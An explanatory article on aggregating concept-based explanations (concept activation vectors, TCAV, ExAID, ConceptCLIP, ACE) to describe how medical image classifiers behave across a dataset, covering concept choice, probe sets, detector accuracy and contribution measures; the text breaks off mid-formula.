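# Describing a medical image classifier's overall behaviour by aggregating concept explanations across a dataset

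## From one explained diagnosis to a description of the classifier

A medical image classifier takes a picture, such as a chest X-ray or a magnified photograph of a mole, and returns a score for each of several possible diagnoses. Most current classifiers are deep neural networks trained on thousands of images that doctors have already diagnosed. Such a network can be accurate without showing why it classified a particular mole as melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. A concept explanation uses doctors' terms to describe how much a visual feature, such as an irregular pigment network in a mole or a pacemaker on an X-ray, contributed to the decision. Researchers also combine these explanations across a dataset to describe how the classifier generally behaves and what kinds of error it tends to make.

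### Layers, activations and concepts

The classifier's first layer works on the pixel values, each later layer works on the output of the one before it, and the last produces the diagnostic scores. For any given image, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called its activation. In a convolutional network, the usual type for images, a layer's output is a stack of small grids, which an analyst flattens into a single row. A stack of 1,000 grids, each with 14 rows and 14 columns, becomes a row of 196,000 numbers.

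Those numbers may mean nothing to a dermatologist. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) treated this as a problem of translating between two spaces, one made of pixel values and activations and the other of the features people think in. They called these features concepts. A concept is any visual feature a person can name, whether clinical (streaks in a mole, an opacity in a lung) or incidental (an ink marking, a ruler beside the lesion). A set of example images defines each concept, so the concept does not have to be one of the classifier's training labels. For some everyday concepts, they found that 30 pictures from a search engine were enough.

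A local explanation accounts for the classifier's output on one image. The best-known form is the saliency map, which colours each pixel by its importance to that output. A global explanation accounts for the classifier's behaviour over a class of images or a whole dataset. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) point out in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* that a doctor deciding about a lesion needs an explanation of that lesion, while dataset-level analysis suits quality assurance of the network.

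### How to fit a concept activation vector

Kim and colleagues make this translation with a concept activation vector, or CAV. Suppose an analyst wants a CAV for streaks, the dark lines that radiate from the edge of some moles. She gathers images with and without streaks, runs them through the trained network, which stays unchanged, and records each image's activation at one chosen layer. She then trains a second, far simpler model, a linear classifier, on these activations to separate the images with streaks from the rest.

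A linear classifier can draw only a flat boundary. If the layer produced just two numbers per image, every image would be a dot on a sheet of paper and the boundary would be a straight line, with most of the streaked moles on one side. With 196,000 numbers nobody can picture the boundary, but the geometry is the same. The linear classifier judges concept *C* to be present in an image *x* when

$$v_C \cdot f_l(x) + b > 0$$

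where $f_l(x)$ is the activation of the image at layer *l*, $b$ is a constant and $v_C$ is a list of weights, one for each number in the activation. The dot stands for multiplying each weight by its matching number and adding up the products. Seen as an arrow, $v_C$ stands at right angles to the boundary (mathematicians call it the normal vector) and points towards the side where the concept is present. That arrow is the CAV.

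The left-hand side of the formula also gives a presence score, which is larger when the concept appears more strongly in the image. But a network can contain information about streaks in a middle layer without using it in the diagnosis. To find out whether the network uses a concept, the analyst needs concept sensitivity, which is how much the classifier's output changes when the activation moves slightly along the CAV.

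Kim and colleagues warn that the fitting procedure always produces a concept activation vector (CAV), even from a random set of images, so the analyst has to check that her CAV separates images that were not used to fit it. How well it does this depends on the layer. In their tests on held-out images, the linear classifiers recognised colours well at every layer, but accuracy for objects and other more abstract concepts rose in the later layers.

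The images without the concept need to be chosen as carefully as the images with it. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept activation vectors*, treat the CAV as a random quantity because a different draw of example images would have given a different vector. They find that it can depend strongly on the non-concept images, a choice they describe as rather arbitrary. In dermatology, a CAV that separates streaked moles from photographs of furniture may point towards moles in general. Lucieri, Malik and colleagues (2020), who first applied CAVs to skin lesions in *On Interpretability of Deep Learning based Skin Lesion Classifiers*, avoided this problem by taking both groups from the same collections of lesion images.

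Some later work drops the linear classifier. In *ConEx* (2026), the CAV is the average activation of images with the concept minus the average activation of images without it. *ConEx* argues, based on a 2019 result by Martin and Weller, that this difference is more robust to small perturbations than a fitted boundary.

### ExAID, a complete example

*ExAID* (Lucieri, Bajwa and colleagues, 2022) combines these parts into one system for dermatology. Its classifier sorts dermoscopic images (magnified photographs of the skin) into melanoma and naevus, the ordinary mole. The researchers assembled about 7,500 images from three public collections, ISIC2019, derm7pt and PH2, and removed duplicates and poor-quality images, including those with systematic artefacts. Only derm7pt and PH2 had expert concept labels, which left 1,023 images for fitting and testing the CAVs.

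Dermatologists already use these concepts. A pigment network is a grid of connected brown lines. An even grid usually goes with a benign mole, while an uneven one can be a clue to melanoma. Dots and globules are small pigmented spots. Like streaks, they are reassuring when regular and suspicious when irregular. Regression structures are areas of fine grey-blue dots, or of skin whiter than its surroundings, and they point strongly to melanoma. A blue-whitish veil, which is a structureless blue patch under a pale haze, also points strongly to melanoma.

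For each concept, the researchers fitted the linear classifier 200 times on different divisions of the data and averaged the resulting directions into one CAV. Given a new image, ExAID computes a presence score for every concept. It then locates each concept by blurring one patch of the image after another and recording how the presence score changes. The patches that affect the score most make up a map of the concept.

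A set of rules then turns the numbers into a sentence. Thresholds taken from the concept training data classify each concept as absent, moderate evidence or strong evidence. The sign of the concept sensitivity determines where the concept goes in the sentence, with evidence against the predicted diagnosis placed after the word "despite". The rules use only the sign because the researchers had no meaningful scale for comparing the size of different concepts' influence. A reader can learn that a veil counted against the diagnosis, but not how much.

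In one example, the network wrongly classified a lesion as a naevus, and the sentence explaining the diagnosis listed streaks, irregular dots and globules, and a blue-whitish veil after the word "despite". That would give a dermatologist three good reasons to look again. In other examples, the concepts themselves were wrong. White blobs in one image may have been mistaken for dots and globules, and the network mistook a blue naevus, a benign blue mole, for a melanoma with a veil.

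All of this belongs to ExAID's diagnostic mode, which serves a doctor with one patient. A second, educational mode covers a whole dataset. It combines performance figures for each diagnosis with global statistics for each concept. Users can filter the images by the patient's age, the concepts experts marked, the concepts ExAID detected or whether the diagnosis was right, and a chart of the data changes with the selection. They can also display one concept's map on every image at once, which would make a repeated mistake, such as maps that fall outside the lesion, easy to see. Another view reduces the activations to a plot in which images with similar activations lie close together.

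### How far the results carry

The diagnostic classifier did well on most tests. The usual measure is the AUC, the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen melanoma a higher melanoma score than a randomly chosen naevus. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.0. Lucieri and colleagues report 0.85 on derm7pt, 0.91 on ISIC2019, 0.92 on ISIC2016, 0.99 on SkinL2 and 1.00 on PH2. The two highest figures come from small sets of 55 and 40 images. The AUC was lower, at 0.70, on the 510 images of ISIC2017.

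The concept detectors performed worse, and a dataset-wide summary depends on them. Lucieri and colleagues scored them with macro F1, which penalises both false alarms and missed cases and averages the scores for "present" and "absent". Guessing would score about 50% at best on this measure.

| Concept | derm7pt and PH2 test images | ISIC2017 | ISIC2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pigment network | 78.74% | 50.37% | no labels |
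| Blue-whitish veil | 71.66% | no labels | no labels |
| Streaks | 70.91% | 51.75% | 56.53% |
| Dots and globules | 63.14% | no labels | 53.03% |
| Regression structures | 59.41% | no labels | no labels |

On ISIC2017, ExAID's detection of pigment networks and streaks was hardly better than chance. A statement such as "most of the missed melanomas in this dataset had no streaks" would therefore be almost worthless, because averaging over more images does not correct for a detector that fails on the whole collection. Lucieri and colleagues suggest two causes, which their experiment cannot separate. The experts who labelled the collections worked to different standards, and many ISIC2017 images contain artefacts, which the researchers had deliberately kept out of the training data to imitate a controlled clinic.

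The clean training data also limit what ExAID's statistics can show. Skin-lesion models are known to learn shortcuts from rulers and surgical ink, which can correlate with the diagnosis in the training images but are not evidence of disease. ExAID's concepts are all clinical, so its statistics have no entry that could show a reliance on rulers.

Lucieri and colleagues compared the concept maps with expert outlines by eye. Some maps matched well, most lay slightly off, and a few had stray spots outside the lesion. In *Explaining AI-based Decision Support Systems using Concept Localization Maps*, Lucieri, Bajwa and colleagues (2020) measured the accuracy of an earlier version of the technique on artificial images of coloured shapes, where they knew the position of every concept. The method that covered patches of the image recovered on average 68% of a concept's true area, against 38% for the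 better of two methods that traced gradients through the network. The maps also extended well beyond the true area, and their best overlap with it, measured as the shared area divided by the total area of the two regions combined, was 26%.

That earlier study also found that a CAV may not represent the concept it is named after, which matters more for global explanations than the percentages do. The researchers fitted CAVs to a network that classified faces as male or female. The maps for the "sideburns" CAV highlighted beards in general and never singled out sideburns, and the maps for "goatee" and "moustache" rarely differed. The network had probably learned one general representation of facial hair, since finer distinctions would not have helped it with its task. Yet the linear classifiers for these concepts had all exceeded 80% accuracy. An analyst who relied on accuracy alone could have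 published a table of the importance of sideburns that actually measured the importance of beards.

Nobody has shown that ExAID's dataset-level mode helps people find faults in a classifier. The German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), which developed the system, advertises it as helping developers "identify biases in the model". The 2022 paper makes a similar claim about failure modes, which are recurring kinds of error tied to an image feature or a patient group. The paper describes filters and displays that might serve this purpose, but reports no trial in which users looked for a known fault with and without them. It leaves evaluation by medical experts to future work. In 2024, Chanda and colleagues noted that nobody had yet examined ExAID's influence on dermatologists.

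A related system has been tested with doctors, but on explanations of single images. Chanda and colleagues showed 116 clinicians a classifier's diagnoses, first alone and then with explanations. The explanations raised the clinicians' confidence and trust, but average accuracy rose only from 72.3% to 73.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. In a later trial with 76 dermatologists, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, found that accuracy rose from 79.9% with the plain classifier to 82.7% with explanations. This is modest evidence that local explanations help with diagnosis, but it has little bearing on whether a summary of thousands of them helps an engineer or a hospital judge the classifier.

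### Why combine explanations at all

The plainest reason to aggregate explanations is their number. ExAID's test set for the diagnostic classifier has 1,500 images. With five concepts per image, that makes 7,500 judgements about whether a concept is present and another 7,500 about its influence. No one will read them all, and someone who reads a few dozen will remember the unusual ones.

The ExAID paper reports that explanations with wrong concepts contained more "moderate" evidence and more contrary evidence than correct ones did, and concludes that the sentences help to express the model's uncertainty. That may be right, and doctors would welcome such a warning sign, but the comparison comes from a handful of pictured lesions. Confirming the pattern would require counting how often contrary evidence accompanied right and wrong answers across all the test images with concept labels.

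Local explanations can also contradict one another within a class, leaving readers to decide which are typical. Kim and colleagues tested how well people do this with saliency maps. They trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written into the image, and established separately whether a network relied more on the object or the caption. Fifty online workers then looked at sets of four pictures with their maps and rated how important the object and the caption were. They identified the more important one 52% of the time, when chance would give 50%, and were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right. People may not do as badly with ExAID's sentences, since the maps named no concepts and workers saw only four pictures at a time. Still, the result suggests that general conclusions about a classifier should be calculated rather than left to a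 reader's impression.

In a medical example from the same paper, a classifier graded diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that threatens the sight of people with diabetes, from 0 to 4. Kim and colleagues summarised each concept by its TCAV score, the share of a class's images for which concept sensitivity is positive. For grade 1, the mild form, the score was fairly high for a kind of aneurysm that doctors associate with a higher grade. The classifier also often mistook grade 1 for grade 2. The doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the model to give that sign less weight at grade 1. The score does not prove that sensitivity to the aneurysms caused the errors, but it gave her something specific to question, which a single misgraded eye would hardly have done.

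Some dataset-wide tables report how often concepts occur rather than how much they influence the diagnosis. *A two-step concept-based approach for enhanced interpretability and trust* lists the concepts its system predicts most often for each diagnosis in derm7pt. These are uniform colour, symmetry and a regular pigment network for naevi, and multiple colours, asymmetry and an atypical network for melanomas. That system bases its diagnosis on the predicted concepts, so their frequencies describe the inputs to its decisions. For an ordinary classifier, the same table would show only which features its melanoma images tend to contain. It could match a dermatology textbook even if the classifier relied on something else.

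A full analysis therefore proceeds in this order:

1. The analyst chooses the concepts, incidental ones included, and gathers images: examples for fitting the CAVs, and a probe set, the images over which she will compute and combine the explanations.
2. For every image in the probe set she measures how strongly each concept appears and how far the classifier's output depends on it.
3. She combines the measurements over a diagnosis, a group of patients or a set of errors.
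4. She checks that each CAV matches its name and that the summary is true of the classifier. The most direct check is an intervention: change the feature in the image, or in the activations, and measure what happens to the output.
5. She uses the summary to look for failure modes, corrects those she can, and measures the corrected classifier again.

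## Choosing the concepts and the images

An analyst studying a mole classifier first has to choose which concepts to test for. She can take them from experts, from a second model trained on images and their captions, or from the classifier's own activations. Each source requires different resources and tends to introduce a different kind of mistake. The images she chooses to test, called the probe set, determine which patients her conclusions apply to.

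### Concepts from experts

The most direct method is to have doctors mark which features appear in each image. PH2 and derm7pt, the collections used for ExAID's CAVs, have such labels for magnified images of moles, and SkinCon has them for a range of skin diseases. The labels use terms that dermatologists already know, but a specialist has to check every image for every concept, which is why most of ExAID's images had no concept labels. Specialists also differ on what counts as a given feature, so "streaks" in one collection may not match "streaks" in another. Sauter, Lodde and colleagues (2022) point out in *Validating Automatic Concept-Based Explanations for AI-Based Digital Histopathology* that the list of concepts can also be biased, because people choose the ones they expect to matter.

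Concepts take less work to label in chest X-rays, since a radiologist has usually written a report on each one. Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2025), in *Explainability Through Human-Centric Design for XAI in Lung Cancer Detection*, used such reports to build XpertXAI, a concept bottleneck model. In this kind of model, one network predicts the concepts from the image, and a second, smaller model predicts the diagnosis from those concepts alone. They took 35,893 X-rays with their reports from MIMIC-CXR, a public American collection. A consultant radiologist needed about 20 minutes to list the concepts that point to healthy lungs or to one of five conditions. The final list had 17 concepts, such as "mass", "nodule" and "enlarged heart". A program then searched every report for matching phrases, skipped negative mentions such as "no nodule", and recorded each concept as present or absent.

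Labels made this way record what a radiologist wrote, which may differ from what the image shows. If the radiologist left out a minor finding, the program counts it as absent. Some of the 17 concepts are also hardly visual features. "Infection" and "pneumonitis" (inflammation of the lung) are close to the diagnosis of pneumonia itself, so learning that a classifier relied on "infection" would not tell a doctor which features of the image it had used.

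Rafferty and colleagues compared XpertXAI with XCBs, a bottleneck model that extracts concepts from radiology reports without an expert's list. On 3,590 test X-rays, XpertXAI had an F1 score of 0.842 for concepts, compared with 0.799 for XCBs. F1 combines precision, the share of predicted concepts that are correct, with recall, the share of true concepts that the model predicts.

The comparison was uneven. Rafferty and colleagues scored XpertXAI on its top two concepts and XCBs on its top five, so on an X-ray with only one or two true concepts, at least three of the five XCBs concepts had to be wrong. The correct answers also came from the radiologist's phrase list, which XpertXAI had been trained on and XCBs had not. The published precision and recall (0.772 and 0.882 for XpertXAI, 0.588 and 0.854 for XCBs) would give F1 scores of about 0.82 and 0.70 by the usual formula, and the researchers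 do not explain why their reported F1 scores differ.

A radiologist also rated the explanations of 60 X-rays, 40 with cancer and 20 healthy, from 0 (clinically irrelevant) to 3 (fully relevant). XpertXAI's explanations scored 3 on all the healthy images and most of the cancerous ones, and the radiologist's only complaint was that it sometimes confused masses with nodules. XCBs often scored 2 or 3 on the cancerous images but tended to report abnormalities in healthy lungs. This suggests that an expert's list keeps irrelevant concepts out of an explanation. But the list is one person's opinion, and the paper mentions no second expert who checked it or the ratings.

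### Labels from an image-text model

An image-text model can label concepts without any expert marking the images. It has two networks, one that turns an image into a list of numbers and one that turns a piece of text into a list of the same length. Training on pictures with captions makes the two lists similar when the picture and the text belong together. To look for streaks, the analyst writes a short description of streaks and calculates how closely it matches each image:

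$$s_C(x) = \frac{i_x \cdot t_C}{\lVert i_x \rVert \, \lVert t_C \rVert}$$

Here $i_x$ is the list for image *x*, $t_C$ is the list for the description of concept *C*, and the double bars stand for the length of each list when drawn as an arrow. The result, called the cosine similarity, is 1 when the two arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

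A similarity of 0.3 does not mean much alone, because no fixed value separates "present" from "absent". The usual solution is to write a second description that denies the concept, such as "no streaks", and compare the two:

$$p_C(x) = \frac{e^{a s_+}}{e^{a s_+} + e^{a s_-}}$$

where $s_+$ and $s_-$ are the similarities to the positive and negative descriptions and $a$ is a scale that the model learned in training. The presence score $p_C(x)$ runs from 0 to 1 and exceeds one half when the positive description fits better.

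ConceptCLIP applies this method to ten types of medical image. Nie, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Explainable Biomedical Foundation Model via Large-Scale Concept-Enhanced Vision-Language Pre-training*, trained it on 23 million figures and captions from open-access articles. A program extracted the medical terms from each caption, and part of the training matched those terms to regions of the image. When ConceptCLIP scores a concept, it combines the similarity for the whole image with the similarity for the regions that fit best. Adding a concept costs the analyst only a few sentences of text. (MONET works in a similar way on skin images alone.)

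The labels take little effort to produce, but many are wrong. Nie and colleagues tested ConceptCLIP on five collections with expert concept labels. On four of these, they also built a bottleneck model that predicted the diagnosis from ConceptCLIP's concept similarities.

| Collection | Type of image | AUC for concepts | AUC for diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkinCon | Skin disease | 0.72 | 0.80 |
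| Derm7pt | Magnified moles | 0.69 | not tested |
| BrEaST | Breast ultrasound | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| WBCAtt | White blood cells | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| LUNA16 | Chest CT | 0.59 | 0.69 |

ConceptCLIP's average AUC for concepts was 0.65, which means that when it compared an image that had a concept with one that lacked it, it ranked them in the wrong order about a third of the time. It was still the best of the five models tested. Nie and colleagues report a 10.9% gain over PMC-CLIP, an earlier medical model, but that percentage is relative, and the average AUC rose by only 0.06.

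ConceptCLIP was poor at recognising the named features of blood cells, yet a simple model that used only its concept similarities classified the cells almost perfectly, scoring 0.99. The similarities must therefore have carried much information about cell type that had little to do with the concepts' names. An analyst could easily mistake the high score for proof that the concepts were right. Captions may be part of the cause. They often mention a disease together with its typical features, so a model that learns from them may come to associate a feature's name with the whole appearance of the disease.

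Nie and colleagues also labelled image collections that had no expert concepts. GPT-4, a general language model, supplied the list of concepts, and ConceptCLIP marked which ones appeared in each image. For each concept, the researchers then subtracted the share of images containing it in one class from the share in the other. Cavitation (a hole in the lung tissue) and consolidation (lung filled with fluid or other material) were more common in X-rays of tuberculosis, while clear lung fields were more common in normal ones. Doctors would expect both results, but concept frequencies describe the images rather than what a classifier relies on.

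The 2026 journal version added a test with clinicians. In its summary, *An Explainable Biomedical Foundation Model via Large-Scale Concept-Enhanced Vision–Language Pre-training*, SmartX Lab, the group that developed ConceptCLIP, reports that eight clinicians judged 92 cases before and after seeing the model's concept heatmaps. Their accuracy in identifying clinical findings rose from 68.1% to 76.2%. Some of that gain could have come from looking at the same case twice, and the test covered explanations of single images. SmartX Lab's warning that the region matching may occasionally fix on artefacts or image noise is more relevant to labelling a whole dataset.

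### Concepts from the classifier's own activations

With an expert's list or an image-text model, somebody has to think of each concept beforehand. In concept discovery, a program instead looks for recurring patterns in the classifier's activations, and a person then tries to work out what they represent.

The best-known method for finding concepts automatically is automated concept-based explanations (ACE). It takes images from one class and cuts them, at several sizes, into patches that each have similar colour and texture throughout. It fills the area around each patch with grey, passes the patch through the classifier and records the activation. It then groups patches with similar activations and treats each group as a candidate concept. Finally, it fits a CAV to each group and computes a TCAV score for each concept.

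Other methods factorise the activations. A convolutional layer produces a list of numbers for each position in the image, and in many networks none of these numbers is negative. If the analyst stacks the lists from *n* positions into a table *A* with *p* columns, she can look for two smaller tables, also without negative numbers, whose product comes close to it:

$$A \approx U W$$

Each of the *k* rows of *W* is a direction in the activations that serves as a candidate concept. *U*, with *n* rows and *k* columns, records how much of each concept is present at each position. Since neither matrix has negative entries, the concepts can only add up, which tends to yield recognisable parts. The ICE method factorises the layer's output in this way, and CRAFT does so for square patches of the image.

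Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, describe several weaknesses in earlier concept methods. ACE's grey filling and resizing distort the patches and can change the classifier's response to them. ACE also discards unusual patches and groups without measuring how much information is lost. CRAFT needs no filling, but it still resizes patches and does not measure how much of the classifier's output its concepts together explain. The number of concepts is also often arbitrary. The ICE paper uses 10, and the ACE and CRAFT papers use 25. Grobrügge and colleagues worked with everyday photographs, which are easier to read than medical images because people can recognise most of the objects at a glance.

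Sauter and colleagues tested ACE on microscope slides of skin cancer. They trained small networks on square tiles cut from the slides and deliberately gave some of the networks a fault, so that they knew what ACE should find. For comparison, they also made heatmaps with Guided Grad-CAM.

The easiest fault to find was a red square in the corner of every cancerous tile. The network classified the test tiles perfectly, but one of ACE's groups consisted entirely of red squares and had a TCAV score of 1.0, so even someone without medical training could see the problem.

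In another experiment, all the melanomas came from one archive and all the other tumours from a second, with different staining and scanning. ACE found only one significant concept, which had no particular cell shape or texture. Sauter and colleagues admit that this fault may be hard to recognise by eye. They confirmed it by listing where the patches came from, which showed that all were from the same archive.

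The researchers also halved the share of tumour tiles in one network's training data, and for another they left out slides containing the reticular dermis, a deep, collagen-rich layer of the skin. In both cases most of ACE's significant concepts pointed towards healthy tissue, whereas those of the corresponding sound network had pointed mainly towards cancer. A reader could tell from the charts of TCAV scores that something was wrong, but not which fault was responsible. The effect of halving the tumour tiles is also uncertain, because the test set contained only about ten of the 60 slides used in that experiment.

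Sauter and colleagues also had trouble interpreting the concepts from a network with no planted fault. The network separated melanoma from other skin tumours with a balanced accuracy of 94.3%, and ACE found two significant concepts. Both showed cell nuclei of roughly the same size, shape and colour, and they differed most obviously in the surrounding tissue. The patches were too small for a confident diagnosis. The researchers, some of whom work in a hospital dermatology department, had expected concepts to be more intuitive than heatmaps but found several less intuitive.

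They reached that verdict themselves, without asking independent pathologists to interpret the patches, and they knew which fault they had planted each time. The experiment therefore shows that ACE's output can contain traces of a fault, but not how often someone who did not know which fault to look for would notice them.

Technical problems can also produce false concepts. In early runs, the networks treated the outline of the grey-filled patches as a sign of cancer. The researchers solved this by training the networks on images with random grey areas, but an analyst who only has a finished classifier can't use that solution. They chose the number of groups by trial and error. Too many groups produced duplicates, and too few mixed unrelated patches together. Discovery avoids the initial labelling, but someone still has to name the groups it finds. Having two experts name them separately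 would at least reveal which groups have no clear meaning.

*Concept-based explanation of gene expression prediction from H&E images* (Muench, Thielmann and colleagues, 2026) uses concept discovery in pathology to link tissue appearance to a model's predictions of gene activity, which is a different task from diagnosis.

### Ink, rulers and drains

An expert asked for the signs of melanoma will not mention a ruler, but rulers and ink can become shortcuts for a classifier because doctors are more likely to measure or mark a lesion that worries them. Similarly, a drain is a common treatment for a collapsed lung, so a classifier that recognises drains on chest X-rays will find many of the patients already under treatment and may miss those who still need it.

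The list has to include these incidental concepts because the result can only show concepts that are on it. Like ExAID's concepts, XpertXAI's 17 are all clinical, so a summary based on them would look complete even if the classifier depended heavily on drains.

An omitted concept can also distort the scores of the others. Suppose an analyst fits a CAV for "absent lung markings", a sign of a collapsed lung, and most of her examples also contain a drain. The linear classifier can use any feature that separates these examples from the comparison images, so the CAV may point partly towards drains. She would then conclude from her table that the image classifier recognises the clinical sign when it had actually detected the drain. To avoid this, she should record both features and include images that have one without the other.

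Incidental concepts are usually easier to label than clinical ones. Anyone can spot a ruler or a patch of purple ink, and a simple program can measure dark corners and image borders, which may differ between cameras and hospitals. The body site is often in the patient's record and should be included as a concept because some diagnoses are more common on the face than on the back.

Discovery can add features that nobody thought of, as it did with the red square, but it can easily miss a feature that depends on position. Sauter and colleagues left out an experiment on a fault tied to the centre of the image because ACE shows each patch without its surroundings. Image borders pose the same difficulty, so measuring them directly is safer.

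### Which images to explain

The probe set can come from the training data, from images the classifier has not seen, or from another hospital. Training images show which features the classifier uses on the examples it learned from. They are poorly suited to studying mistakes, because a network often classifies nearly all of them correctly and may have memorised some.

Held-out images from the same source as the training data show how the classifier behaves on new patients similar to those it was trained on. But they contain the same shortcuts, so a classifier that relies on one will still look accurate. In the experiment with the two archives, the network scored 100% on held-out tiles because they had the same difference in staining. A summary computed on such images can reveal that the classifier relies on a shortcut if the list of concepts includes it, but cannot show how much accuracy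 the classifier will lose on images from other sources.

To check whether the summary holds elsewhere, the analyst needs images from another hospital. If the summary changes there, the classifier may be using different features, or the concept detectors may have stopped working, as ExAID's did on an unfamiliar collection. Nie and colleagues found such a change when they looked for the concepts most closely linked to pneumonia. In one American collection, effusion (fluid around the lung) was among the top four. After they added images from Vietnamese hospitals, including children's X-rays, opacities replaced it. They consider the second list closer to the radiologists' view. But they fitted a separate bottleneck model to each collection and averaged the weights, so the change does not show how one fixed classifier would behave in both places.

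Held-out images should also come from different patients, not just different visits. The supplementary tables of *CLEAR* (2026), a concept-based model for radiology, list 377,110 MIMIC-CXR images from 65,379 patients for one stage of its training, an average of nearly six per patient. Splitting such a collection at random by image would put many patients on both sides. *CLEAR* keeps the training and evaluation patients apart. For the same reason, the images used to fit the CAVs should not come from patients in the probe set.

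The right balance of diagnoses in the probe set also depends on the question. Suppose ink appears in 30% of melanomas and 5% of naevi. It would then appear in 17.5% of the images in a probe set with equal numbers of each, but in only 5.5% of the images from a clinic where 2% of the lesions are melanomas and the rest are naevi. A balanced set helps the analyst compare the two diagnoses, but to describe the classifier's everyday behaviour, she has to weight the results by how common each diagnosis is in practice.

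The analyst also needs images of every diagnosis from every source. If all the melanomas come from one archive and all the other tumours from another, no summary can show whether the classifier is responding to the disease or to the archive. The patients' median age also differed between the two groups in Sauter and colleagues' data, at 58 years for melanoma and 70 for the other tumours. Sex, skin tone and type of equipment can cause the same problem, so it helps to tabulate them against the diagnosis before computing any explanations.

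Excluding images limits which patients the conclusions apply to. Rafferty and colleagues kept only X-rays taken from back to front, to reduce unwanted differences between images. Patients too ill to stand are usually X-rayed from front to back in bed, and they are also the most likely to have tubes and drains. Results from the selected images may not hold for these patients.

Finally, the analyst should count how many images contain each concept. Suppose 20 melanomas in the probe set have ink on them and concept sensitivity is positive for 14, or 70%. If the images are independent, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points. With 200 images it would be about 6 points. Looking only at errors reduces the count further. If a classifier misses 10% of 1,000 melanomas and a fifth of the missed melanomas have a blue-whitish veil, only 20 images remain, and dividing them by age or skin tone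 would leave very few in each group to compare.

### Can the concepts be detected on these images?

As a last check before measuring the classifier, she has an expert label a sample of the probe set without seeing the presence scores, then compares the labels with the scores. A random sample of 100 images may contain only two or three examples of a rare concept, in which case she has to find more.

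A weak detector can hide a real difference almost completely. If *h* is the share of images with the concept that the detector marks as present, and *f* is the share of images without it that the detector also marks as present, then

$$\text{apparent difference} = (h - f) \times \text{true difference}$$

when *h* and *f* are the same in both groups. Suppose a veil appears in 50% of the melanomas a classifier misses and in 10% of those it catches. A detector with *h* at 60% and *f* at 40%, roughly what an AUC of 0.65 allows, would report 50% and 42%. The true difference of 40 percentage points has shrunk to 8.

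A detector can also create a difference where none exists. If no image at either of two hospitals contains a veil, but the detector falsely detects one in 20% of the images at one hospital and 40% at the other, the summary will show a gap of 20 percentage points. The analyst should therefore check the detector's accuracy on each concept separately for every diagnosis, hospital and patient group that she plans to compare.

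If a detector fails, the analyst can refit it on images from the same source as the probe set, or pay an expert to label the concept by hand. Sometimes a broader concept is enough. For example, XpertXAI confused masses with nodules, which a single concept covering both would have avoided. If nothing works, she should list the concept as "not measured", so readers do not take a missing score to mean the classifier ignores it.

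## Measuring what a concept contributes to one decision

Once the analyst trusts her detectors, she can examine how the classifier reached its output for a single image. She might ask whether a concept is in the image, whether slightly more of it would change the output, or how much of the output depends on its presence. People often confuse these questions, but the answers can be very different for the same mole and concept.

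### Presence, sensitivity and contribution

All three calculations start from *a*, the image's activation at the chosen layer. The later layers turn *a* into the melanoma output, *h(a)*. The analyst scales the CAV, $v_C$, to length 1 so that its original length does not affect the results.

The presence score is the projection of the activation on the CAV, or how far the activation extends in the concept's direction:

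$$\text{presence} = v_C \cdot a$$

The linear classifier also adds a constant, which is the same for every image and which the example below sets to zero.

Concept sensitivity uses the gradient, $\nabla h(a)$, a list of how fast the output rises as each number in the activation increases:

$$\text{sensitivity} = v_C \cdot \nabla h(a)$$

This product is a directional derivative, the rate at which the output changes as the activation starts to move along the CAV.

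A contribution compares the output with the output at a baseline, a reference activation $a'$ that lacks the concept:

$$\text{contribution} = h(a) - h(a'), \qquad a' = a - (v_C \cdot a)\,v_C$$

This baseline removes the part of the activation that lies along the CAV and leaves the rest unchanged.

In a hypothetical layer with two neurons, the activation for one mole is (2, 1), the CAV for streaks is (0.6, 0.8), and the gradient of the melanoma output is (0.5, −0.25).

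- The presence score is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0.
- The sensitivity is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.8 × (−0.25) = 0.1.
- Removing the streaks moves the activation to (0.8, −0.6). If the output is linear, with the same gradient everywhere and no constant, it falls from 0.75 to 0.55, so the contribution is 0.2.

The streaks are strongly present, since their presence score of 2.0 is close to 2.24, the maximum for an activation of this length. But their sensitivity is less than a fifth of the maximum possible here, 0.56, so they matter little to the output. A different concept with the CAV (1, 0) would have the same presence score but a contribution of 1.0, five times that of the streaks.

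In this linear example, the contribution equals presence times sensitivity. In a real network, the gradient changes from one activation to another, so this product can misstate the contribution. Removing a concept can also produce an activation that no image could give, such as (0.8, −0.6), because many layers never produce negative numbers. The network's output for such an activation may mean little.

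*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), a review, argues that clinicians can audit concept-based explanations directly. This is true of whether a concept is present, because a dermatologist can look for streaks in a mole herself. Sensitivity and contribution are properties of the network, so she can't check them by looking at the mole.

### When the output has levelled off

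Most classifiers convert a raw score into a probability using a curve that flattens near 0 and 1. Suppose a blue-whitish veil raises a mole's raw melanoma score from 0 to 5. The probability rises from 0.50 to 0.993, so the veil contributes 0.493. But the curve's slope at a raw score of 5 is only 0.0066, and multiplying that slope by the five-unit increase gives an estimated contribution of 0.033. An analyst who relied on the gradient would wrongly conclude that the veil hardly affected the diagnosis.

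For classifiers with several diagnoses, *Concept attribution* (Graziani, Andrearczyk and colleagues, 2020) takes the gradient of the raw score instead of the probability. This avoids the flattening that occurs when the score is converted to a probability, but neurons in earlier layers can level off too. The most common kind of neuron outputs zero for any negative input, so its gradient there is zero.

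Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021), in *Best of both worlds*, address the problem by combining CAVs with integrated gradients, a method that normally measures the importance of pixels. The analyst draws a straight line from a baseline activation to the image's activation and computes concept sensitivity at many points along it. She then averages these sensitivities and multiplies the result by the distance the activation has moved in the direction of the CAV:

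$$\text{contribution} = (a - a') \cdot v_C \int_0^1 v_C \cdot \nabla h\big(a' + \alpha(a - a')\big)\, d\alpha$$

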